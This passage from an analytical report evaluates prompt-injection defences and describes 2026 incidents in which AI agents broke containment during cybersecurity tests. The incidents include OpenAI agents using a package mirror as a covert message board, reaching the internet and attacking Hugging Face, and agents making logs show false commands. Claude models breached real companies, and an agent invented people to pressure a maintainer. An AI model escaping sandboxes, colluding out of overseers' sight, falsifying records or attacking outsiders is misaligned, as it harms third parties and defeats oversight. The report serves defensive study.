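The remaining defence, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained model, so it has no Gemini version. The fixed attack succeeded against it 5% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The prompting defences barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but they gave almost no protection. PIGuard gave better protection but roughly halved the agent's usefulness. Several defences slowed the attacker down. Among the cases that the search eventually broke, it needed a median of 13 queries against the undefended agent and 46 against PIGuard, both well within the number of attempts available to a supplier who can send 200 emails.

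Results also varied by model. With no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced that to 47%, the defence's best result on any of the four models tested.

These attackers had advantages that a supplier would usually lack. When attacking a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues justify this by saying they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. That is the right standard for testing a claim that a filter stops prompt injection, but it overstates the immediate risk from someone who sees only whether an attack worked. Such an attacker could still download one of the public filters and practise on it first.

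### Counting success in public competitions

People found attacks that the automated search missed. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

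A larger competition took place earlier in 2025 on an online platform run by Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants played dishonest users as well as outsiders. In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records, so the agent's safeguards fail even though no third party has hijacked it.

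Just over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3%. The competition's average success rate is higher, which can happen when an average gives every model or scenario equal weight. Suppose participants break one agent in 10 of 20 attempts, then turn to a tougher one and break it once in 980 attempts. Overall, they succeed in 11 of 1,000 attempts, or 1.1%, but the average of the two agents' rates is about 25%. This pattern is more likely in competitions because people tend to move on from a target once they have broken it.

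Success rates per attempt are also hard to interpret. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 28.8% of submissions in one scenario succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43.7% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and many may have been beginners or have resubmitted the same text. An operator learns more from the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded within a stated number of attempts.

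### Newer models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, developers reported much lower figures. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude on attacks carried over from a later Gray Swan competition. But these attacks were again a fixed set and were not adapted to the new models. Anthropic's figure of 5–6% for Claude Opus 4.7 after 100 adaptive attempts is a better guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

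Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured what happens when the attacker gets more attempts and a stronger model. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring session. A model can't pass this test by recognising that an action is dangerous, so the test isolates whether it follows instructions from the wrong source. The team switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded:

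| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 1% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

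A tester with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was almost immune, but the stronger attacker succeeded in about one scenario in three. This is a serious problem for any safety claim that rests on the model alone, because the claim can become false when someone else releases a better model for attackers to use, even if the operator changes nothing.

The 34% isn't an estimate of how often criminals could steal data from a Gemini product. Real attacks often have harmful goals, which give the model another reason to refuse, and Google's surrounding defences would normally be on. The team ran one small test with those defences active, using 80 AgentDojo cases, GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target. The attacker succeeded in six cases within 25 queries, and an existing open-source attack tool succeeded in two. The low numbers might reflect Google's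 defences, the harmful goals or the smaller budget, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### One attacker against ten defences

An operator choosing a safeguard needs different kinds tested against the same attacker. Ma and colleagues did this with AutoDojo, which adapts attacks to whatever defence is in place. Their attacker is weaker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It isn't told which defence it faces, it receives only the number of times each attempt succeeded, and it gets six rounds of revision for each goal. These limits are closer to those of a supplier who can send messages and see whether anything comes back.

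The researchers tested ten defences. Two add warnings to the prompt, four filter what the agent reads, and four limit what it can do. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini, which was easier to hijack than the other four models in the main tests. The last column shows results from runs without an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | User tasks completed |
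|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
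| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one because the experiment required AutoDojo to produce new text and didn't let it reuse the attacks it started from. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is more realistic.

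The rise in the attack's success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% is the paper's most extreme example. On the other four models, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases. Nasr and colleagues had broken the same filter far more often, but they used other models, other cases and a much larger budget. Their attacker's access to the filter's score may have mattered less than expected. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the filter's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that no longer hijacked the agent. Doubling the rounds of revision to 12 raised its success rate to 30.8%.

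The banking case shows why even a filter that recognises commands well can miss an attack. The fixed attack gave the agent an order, and PIGuard removed most of it. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill with a false account number and contained no orders, so the filter let all of it through and the agent paid the attacker.

The user's wording also affects the risk. A user can specify an action in full, name the action but leave details such as the amount to a file, or leave the action itself open by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the user left details to a file and 54.2% when the user left the action open. The last figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks. The team found the same pattern in two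 of AgentDyn's three sets of tasks, but not in the third. Asking an agent for "the unit price in this quote" is probably less risky than telling it to deal with the morning's email.

### Whether enforcement outside the model does better

Filters run outside the agent's model, but most are models themselves and have to judge what a text means. The stronger claim is about defences that limit the agent's actions. CaMeL keeps the agent's plan away from untrusted data, and Progent checks each tool call against a list of privileges. DRIFT compares the agent's steps with a plan derived from the user's request. ROPE traces where sensitive values came from and blocks a call if, for example, an account number came from untrusted text.

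Ma and colleagues' results support that claim. No defence of this kind let through more than 9.0% of adaptive attacks on any of the five models, and CaMeL stopped all of them on GPT-4o-mini. In these measurements, Progent was safer and more useful than PIGuard.

Several details limit this result. Progent and DRIFT each depend on a language model to write rules or plans while the agent works. To save money, the AutoDojo team developed its attacks against one such model and scored them against another, so an attacker who practised on the target model would probably do better. Progent also did worse than its average when DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the agent and the user left the action open, with attacks succeeding in five of 24 cases. ROPE's results need independent confirmation because its developers include several members of the AutoDojo team.

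Seven of 389 attacks succeeded against CaMeL when GPT-5.4-mini ran the agent, and the number was the same for fixed and adaptive attacks. According to Ma and colleagues, rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL or ROPE as long as their policies are correct. An operator therefore has to test the policies for the department's own tools, because a good score on someone else's benchmark doesn't show that those policies are correct.

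These studies never tested the most powerful attackers against the most restrictive designs. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where the right steps depend partly on what the agent reads, because an attacker could then try to steer the agent's legitimate choices toward a harmful result.

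Narisetty and colleagues ran a small study of this kind on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases on average over three runs. Progent reduced that to 4.2%. The team then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at the part of Progent most likely to fail, the language model that can widen the list of permitted actions. This attack, which presented the forbidden action as a routine step that already had approval, succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

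Adapting the attack unexpectedly lowered its success rate from 4.2% to 2.6%. The team attributes this to the gentler wording, which was meant to reassure the model that writes the policy but also made the agent less likely to obey. The fall may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The averages include the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded under any condition. Without them, the three rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The sample was small, with eight user tasks from each of three areas, and the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template.

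Narisetty's team works for a company that develops agent-security tools and describes its findings as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. The findings do agree with two other results. Progent's developers reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks with a stronger model, and AutoDojo barely changed Progent's score on GPT-4o-mini. All three attempts to break Progent failed, but they were modest. None included an attack that stays entirely within the actions Progent permits, which is probably what a well-informed attacker would try.

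### An output filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler test, in which an attacking model tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. The attacker sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. Four defences that relied on the model each leaked all three secrets, or came close, after 49 to 277 rounds, and a filter on incoming messages failed after 39. When the team combined those five defences, the scoring program recorded no leaked secrets in 5,000 attacks, though 23 replies revealed the chatbot's name or fragments of its prompt. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

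The total number of attacks is unclear. The paper describes three runs of 5,000 attacks for the filter alone and three more for all the defences combined, which would make 30,000. The figure of 15,000 matches either set of three runs alone.

A bigger problem is that the filter and the scoring program checked for nearly the same thing. The filter blocked replies containing text from the prompt, and the program counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of seven or more words from the prompt. If the chatbot had encoded a password or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let the reply through and the program would have recorded no leak. The team acknowledges that both can miss encoded and paraphrased secrets. The test was therefore almost certain to record zero leaks, and a positive control with an encoded secret would have revealed this flaw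 in one attempt.

The study also has little to do with hijacked agents, because its attacker was the user and the chatbot had no tools. In the purchasing department, a filter on the agent's replies to the clerk wouldn't detect past orders being sent out through an email tool. The testers also didn't measure whether the filter blocked honest replies. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and they recommend the company's products in the paper.

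The test is more informative about defences that failed slowly. A prompt with security rules at both the beginning and the end leaked only once in the first 250 attacks, revealing a single phrase. By round 277, after about 2,770 attacks, it had leaked the secrets. The attacker's best score stayed low for most of the run and then jumped, so a tester who stopped early would have seen no sign that the defence would fail.

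### How safeguards make agents less useful

A defence that limits an agent's actions can block legitimate tasks for the same reason that it stops attacks. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The account number has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted text. A rule that forbids payments to accounts named in untrusted text will block payment of both forged and genuine invoices.

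The operator can let the clerk approve such payments. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the attacker can then try to deceive the clerk, and that tired approvers become a problem again. They consider the deepest open problem for this kind of defence to be tasks in which an important action has to depend on untrusted text.

Measurements of how much these safeguards reduce task completion vary widely. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by seven percentage points in the comparison with OpenAI's o3 described earlier, and by 25 to 51 points in Ma and colleagues' tests, depending on the model. Progent lowered it by about 4 points on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the same model's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, and 12.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. In Narisetty and colleagues' study, where a small model wrote the policies, Progent reduced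 task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Part of the variation comes from how well the rules suit the tasks. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini kept most of its usefulness on AgentDyn, completing 43.3% of tasks, while 2.9% of adaptive attacks got through. This is the best combination of usefulness and security for this model in either benchmark, though ROPE's own developers again reported the result.

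Filters also make agents less useful, because they delete harmless sentences that the agents need. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most capable model in the AutoDojo paper, PIGuard reduced task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

Whether a strict defence is worthwhile depends partly on the agent's underlying model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases and the agent completed 70.2% of its tasks. Adding CaMeL reduced these figures to 0.5% and 40.4%. Losing 30 points of task completion to prevent about one attack in 80 seems excessive if the agent will never face worse attacks than those in the test. But a stronger attacker can raise the success rate against an undefended agent, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon, whereas CaMeL's protection depends much less on the attacker's skill. The lost usefulness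 may be acceptable for an agent that can send payments, but probably isn't for one that only drafts a table for a clerk.

The purchasing department shouldn't rely on anyone else's figure for usefulness, because Progent reduced usefulness about ten times as much on one benchmark as on another. The department could replay a month of past requests through the protected agent and count how many price tables the clerk would have accepted, how many requests the safeguard blocked, and how often it interrupted the clerk to ask for approval.

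## What real containment failures revealed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. Investigators could compare what each operator had believed about its pipeline with what the pipeline actually allowed. These failures were not planned as experiments, so they have no comparison group or fixed budget.

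### The mirror that OpenAI trusted

OpenAI's technical report is the main source for how its agents reached Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a second account of part of the period. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

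The package mirror in OpenAI's research environment was Artifactory, a commercial product from the software company JFrog. Some workloads could browse the web through a controlled cache, while OpenAI meant others to have no internet access. OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on the threats it understood at the time.

The design for workloads without internet access relied on agents being able to get packages from the mirror and nothing else. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open the links, so it tried to make the mirror fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed, so a test that checked only for internet access would have passed, but the agent left a file on the mirror in the process.

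Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database deliberately used the same ability to leave a note asking other agents to upload the file. Others soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them write to the mirror, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this. In Lampson's terms, the mirror had become a storage channel. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another could now exchange information, although none had yet used the mirror to get out.

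By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. One entry in OpenAI's chronology records agents using the mirror to reach arbitrary outside machines on that date, but another dates the first such request to 4 June. Either way, the route was open for at least a month before the first repair.

An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time, including the message board and the forbidden internet access. So in May, people at OpenAI had evidence against the company's belief, but the evaluations continued to rely on that belief.

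### A repair that lasted less than a day

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the mirror through another unknown flaw. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Within three days they could run their own commands on the mirror.

A monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June that something was scanning the research network for open services. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into the surrounding network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps partly because the agents' assignment was to hack something, which makes hacking look normal. The alarm had worked and the responders had understood much of what they saw, so better detection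 alone wouldn't have helped.

The agents continued until their traffic overloaded the mirror late on 4 July. The outage prompted a second investigation, which found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

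OpenAI now believed it could safely resume cybersecurity evaluations, and it had a little evidence for this. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror had failed. The evaluations restarted on 7 July.

Agents reached a public bug-tracking site at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started at around 21:00 the previous evening, so the repaired boundary may have lasted only about three hours. According to OpenAI, the agents used a previously unknown flaw. The company had fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents could still reach the mirror, which could still reach the internet.

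The agents also revived the message board after discovering that they could put messages in folder names, which required only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages.

OpenAI reports that the unreleased research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. In one of its training runs, the model probed the infrastructure more often over time, and some of that probing earned a reward. Weak containment during training can therefore produce an agent that is better at looking for ways out, and rebuilding a server doesn't change what the model has learned.

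### From the mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second tried to connect directly to the internet, and when OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, it connected through the mirror instead.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

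Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but thought an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. A sandbox designer would have found that motive very hard to foresee, which is a reason to base a boundary on what an agent can reach rather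 than on guesses about its motives.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led staff to ExploitGym, and they began shutting down the evaluation. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the incident, which helped connect the two investigations. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet through the mirror.

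The attack had already died down. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Neither account attributes the end of the attack to an OpenAI safeguard.

OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what to look for. The staff who received the June alert also had grounds to stop the run, but they let it continue.

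### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warn that its summaries contained errors and might have been too charitable to the agents.

OpenAI also limited the investigators' review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the compromise. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The accounts of the events of May, the handling of the June alert and most details of the repair therefore come from OpenAI alone. The company has an interest in presenting itself well, although its chronology includes several decisions that reflect badly on it.

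The transcripts are not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show one command while the system ran another. All of these examples were small, obvious trials of the technique. However, OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or use different definitions.

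### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The incidents followed from a misconfigured third-party environment from Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra.

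Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model attacks a fictional company's network to find a hidden string. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

Claude therefore had no network boundary to break:

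- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, whose name matched a real company's web domain. It attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further into its systems.
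- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reports that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found new flaws in a commercial product. Anthropic therefore sees its own case as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it describes Opus 4.7's behaviour less convincingly, because the model eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and never stopped for that reason.

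The prompt's false statement that there was no internet probably made matters worse, because it led Claude to treat real companies as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The false statement therefore also weakened a safeguard in the model itself, because the model's caution depended on knowing that its actions had real effects. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

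Claude broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often the sandbox failed, because it leaves out runs that had an open internet connection but no break-in. Anthropic selected runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but it doesn't report how many had the connection open. In any run that did, the claim that Claude had no internet access was false, even if Claude solved the exercise without noticing.

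The first of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them all within two days of starting its review on 23 July. It could have found the cause months earlier by checking the connection. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions itself.

### The same contractor at Meta

Meta had a similar incident, also in an environment run by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites unnamed sources who say that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability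 in an outside service.

*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes the statement as brief and vague. The statement leaves open whether the same mistake caused both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. If it did, the incidents are better counted as one containment failure affecting two customers than as two independent pieces of evidence.

A developer that hires an outside tester depends on the tester's network settings, but it can verify them by running a connection check from inside the test machine. The check shows what the machine can actually reach, regardless of what the two companies thought they had agreed.

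### The AI Security Institute's open-internet runs

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models attacked two simulated company networks. The institute ran the agents in virtual machines, deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker.

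In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough, and the runs weren't fully independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

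The most serious action was the attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the model also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match. The name clash in Anthropic's tests had caused much the same confusion.

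These runs show how agents behaved with an open connection, but they did not test the sandbox. The virtual machines held, but the institute found no attempt to break out of them, so this isn't evidence that they would withstand an attack. The agents' internet access doesn't refute any containment claim either, because the institute had allowed it.

The institute had thought that models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone, which was wrong. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had considered open access an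 acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The behaviour went undetected for three days, until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. An agent that had sent the same data over an ordinary web connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

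### The missing tests

In each case, someone could have checked the false belief beforehand. The last column of this table gives the easiest check that, in hindsight, would probably have shown that it was false.

| Case | Belief | Fact | How it came to light | Cheapest prior test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, separation of agents | Agents in different containers could not communicate | They could leave notes on the shared mirror | An internal team saw some of it in May, and responders saw it again in June | Write a file from one container and look for it from another |
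| OpenAI, original mirror | Agents without internet access could use the mirror only to get packages | Flaws let them use the mirror's own internet access | An internal team saw forbidden access in May; an outage in July exposed the administrator-level compromise | Try to open an outside connection from the mirror's own machine |
| OpenAI, rebuilt mirror | The repairs had made it safe to resume | A different flaw reopened the route | An internal alert on 19 July, then a match with Hugging Face's findings | Repeat that connection attempt from the rebuilt mirror |
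| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | They had a live connection | A review of past runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Try to contact a test server from each machine |
| Meta | The test environment was offline | A misconfiguration had connected it | A press report, which Meta confirmed | The same as for Anthropic |
| AI Security Institute | Agents would use the open internet only for their task | Some targeted real people and organisations | Monitoring flagged traffic through Tor | Run the same tasks with a simulated internet |

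The tests for Anthropic and Meta would have taken minutes, but testers would have had to run them on every machine, because one machine being configured correctly doesn't mean the others are.

The result of testing OpenAI's mirror depends on where the tester starts. A simple attempt from inside the container could easily have given a false pass. The agent's attempt on 8 May failed, and so did the three on 6 July, yet the mirror had an exploitable flaw both times. Connecting out from the mirror's own machine would have shown that the claim of no internet access depended on a large piece of commercial software having no such flaw, though it wouldn't have revealed either flaw. OpenAI could then have filled the mirror on a schedule and cut off its live connection, or knowingly accepted the risk.

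The fictional purchasing department also relies on a mirror. OpenAI's agents had to exploit a software flaw to make their mirror fetch outside addresses, but they needed only ordinary permissions to store notes on it. The department should therefore test what an ordinary user can do with its mirror before paying anyone to look for unknown flaws.

A new attack on the rebuilt mirror by a strong model, run inside a second boundary, would have been a better test than any in the table, but it would have cost much more. OpenAI's agents found the new route within a day, so a test of a few days would have had a reasonable chance of finding it too. The team might still have missed it, though, because a large evaluation can include far more attempts than a test team can run.

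### Bad sandboxes or better agents

One interpretation of these cases is that the operators built poor sandboxes. In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) calls misconfigurations by sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Anthropic's and Meta's cases fit this view well, because the machines had an open connection and the agents didn't have to defeat a working sandbox.

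Much of OpenAI's case also involved known kinds of weakness. Under Lampson's 1973 rule, OpenAI had to either confine the mirror or be able to trust it. The company also gave many agents the same credentials and let an evaluation continue after an alert. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from one of the mirror's containers to the machine running it.

The other interpretation is that the sandboxes were reasonable until agents became too capable for them. OpenAI leans towards this view. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. The agents found several unknown flaws in a commercial product and shared them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they also worked together to reach goals that a single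 agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Most companies with a package mirror have never had to defend it against an attacker like that. The AI Security Institute similarly says it considered open internet access acceptable until the models improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI removed the mirror from the affected environment, at first denied all outgoing traffic, and required microVM sandboxes. Engineers knew about all of these measures long before 2026. If the measures hold, containment is still possible with better agents, but workloads that relied on easy access to packages or the web had to lose some of it. Nobody has yet published an attack on the new arrangement that would show whether it holds.

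The purpose of the evaluations also weakens the claim that the old sandbox was reasonable. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software, with production safeguards off and budgets large enough for some agents to work for days. An operator running such a test should expect the agent to attack whatever software it can reach. The same mirror might have been a sensible choice for an agent that drafts price tables with its safeguards on, and OpenAI's later comparison of harnesses suggests that such agents attack infrastructure much less often.

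The first view therefore explains Anthropic's and Meta's incidents almost completely. Explaining OpenAI's takes both views, because the design contained an old mistake that a weaker agent might never have exploited. The two views differ most on what to do next. If these were only careless errors, a checklist of connection tests would be enough. OpenAI's failed repair is good evidence that it wouldn't be, since the company had looked for the problem, found one and fixed it, and the boundary still failed within a day.

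### What incidents leave out

A single incident can refute a containment claim, but even many public incidents are weak evidence of how often containment fails, because operators may not notice or disclose every failure. If n pipelines are in use, a fraction f of them fail, operators notice a fraction d of the failures, and they disclose a fraction r of those they notice, then the expected number of public incidents is n × f × d × r. With 1,000 pipelines, ten public incidents could mean that 1% failed and operators noticed and disclosed every failure. They could equally mean that 20% failed, operators noticed a quarter of the failures, and they disclosed a fifth of those.

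The value of d is probably well below one. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and the company started looking only because a competitor had disclosed one. At OpenAI, only an outage revealed the full compromise of the mirror, and a less disruptive group of agents might have kept its access for longer. Operators are more likely to catch failures that overload a server or use a suspicious network, so the known cases probably overrepresent such failures. A purchasing agent that sent one price list to the wrong address would be much harder to spot.

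Successful containment is even less visible. OpenAI's outbound controls refused a direct connection on 9 July, and the public knows about it only because the agent then found another way out. If the mirror had been secure, the refusal would have appeared only in a log. Elsewhere, sandboxes may have stopped thousands of similar attempts that nobody counted. People who read only incident reports may therefore conclude that safeguards in general don't work.

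The known cases are also unusual. All of them happened in cybersecurity tests where the operator had asked a model to attack something and removed some of its normal safeguards. Frontier developers and a government institute have staff who can search old transcripts, and by July 2026 they were under some pressure to publish what they found. A company that uses an agent for purchasing has fewer people to notice a failure and less reason to announce one.

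Operators could reduce some of this uncertainty by counting blocked attempts as well as breaches, and by recording how many runs used each configuration. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 would have been far more informative if the company had also reported how many runs had the connection open. But even complete records would cover only the attacks that agents tried.

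## How much a clean test result proves

An operator who can't learn a breach rate from public incidents can run a test and count breaches. A count of zero limits how high the rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

### An upper bound from clean runs

Let p be the chance that one run ends in a breach. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean series less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is

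p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

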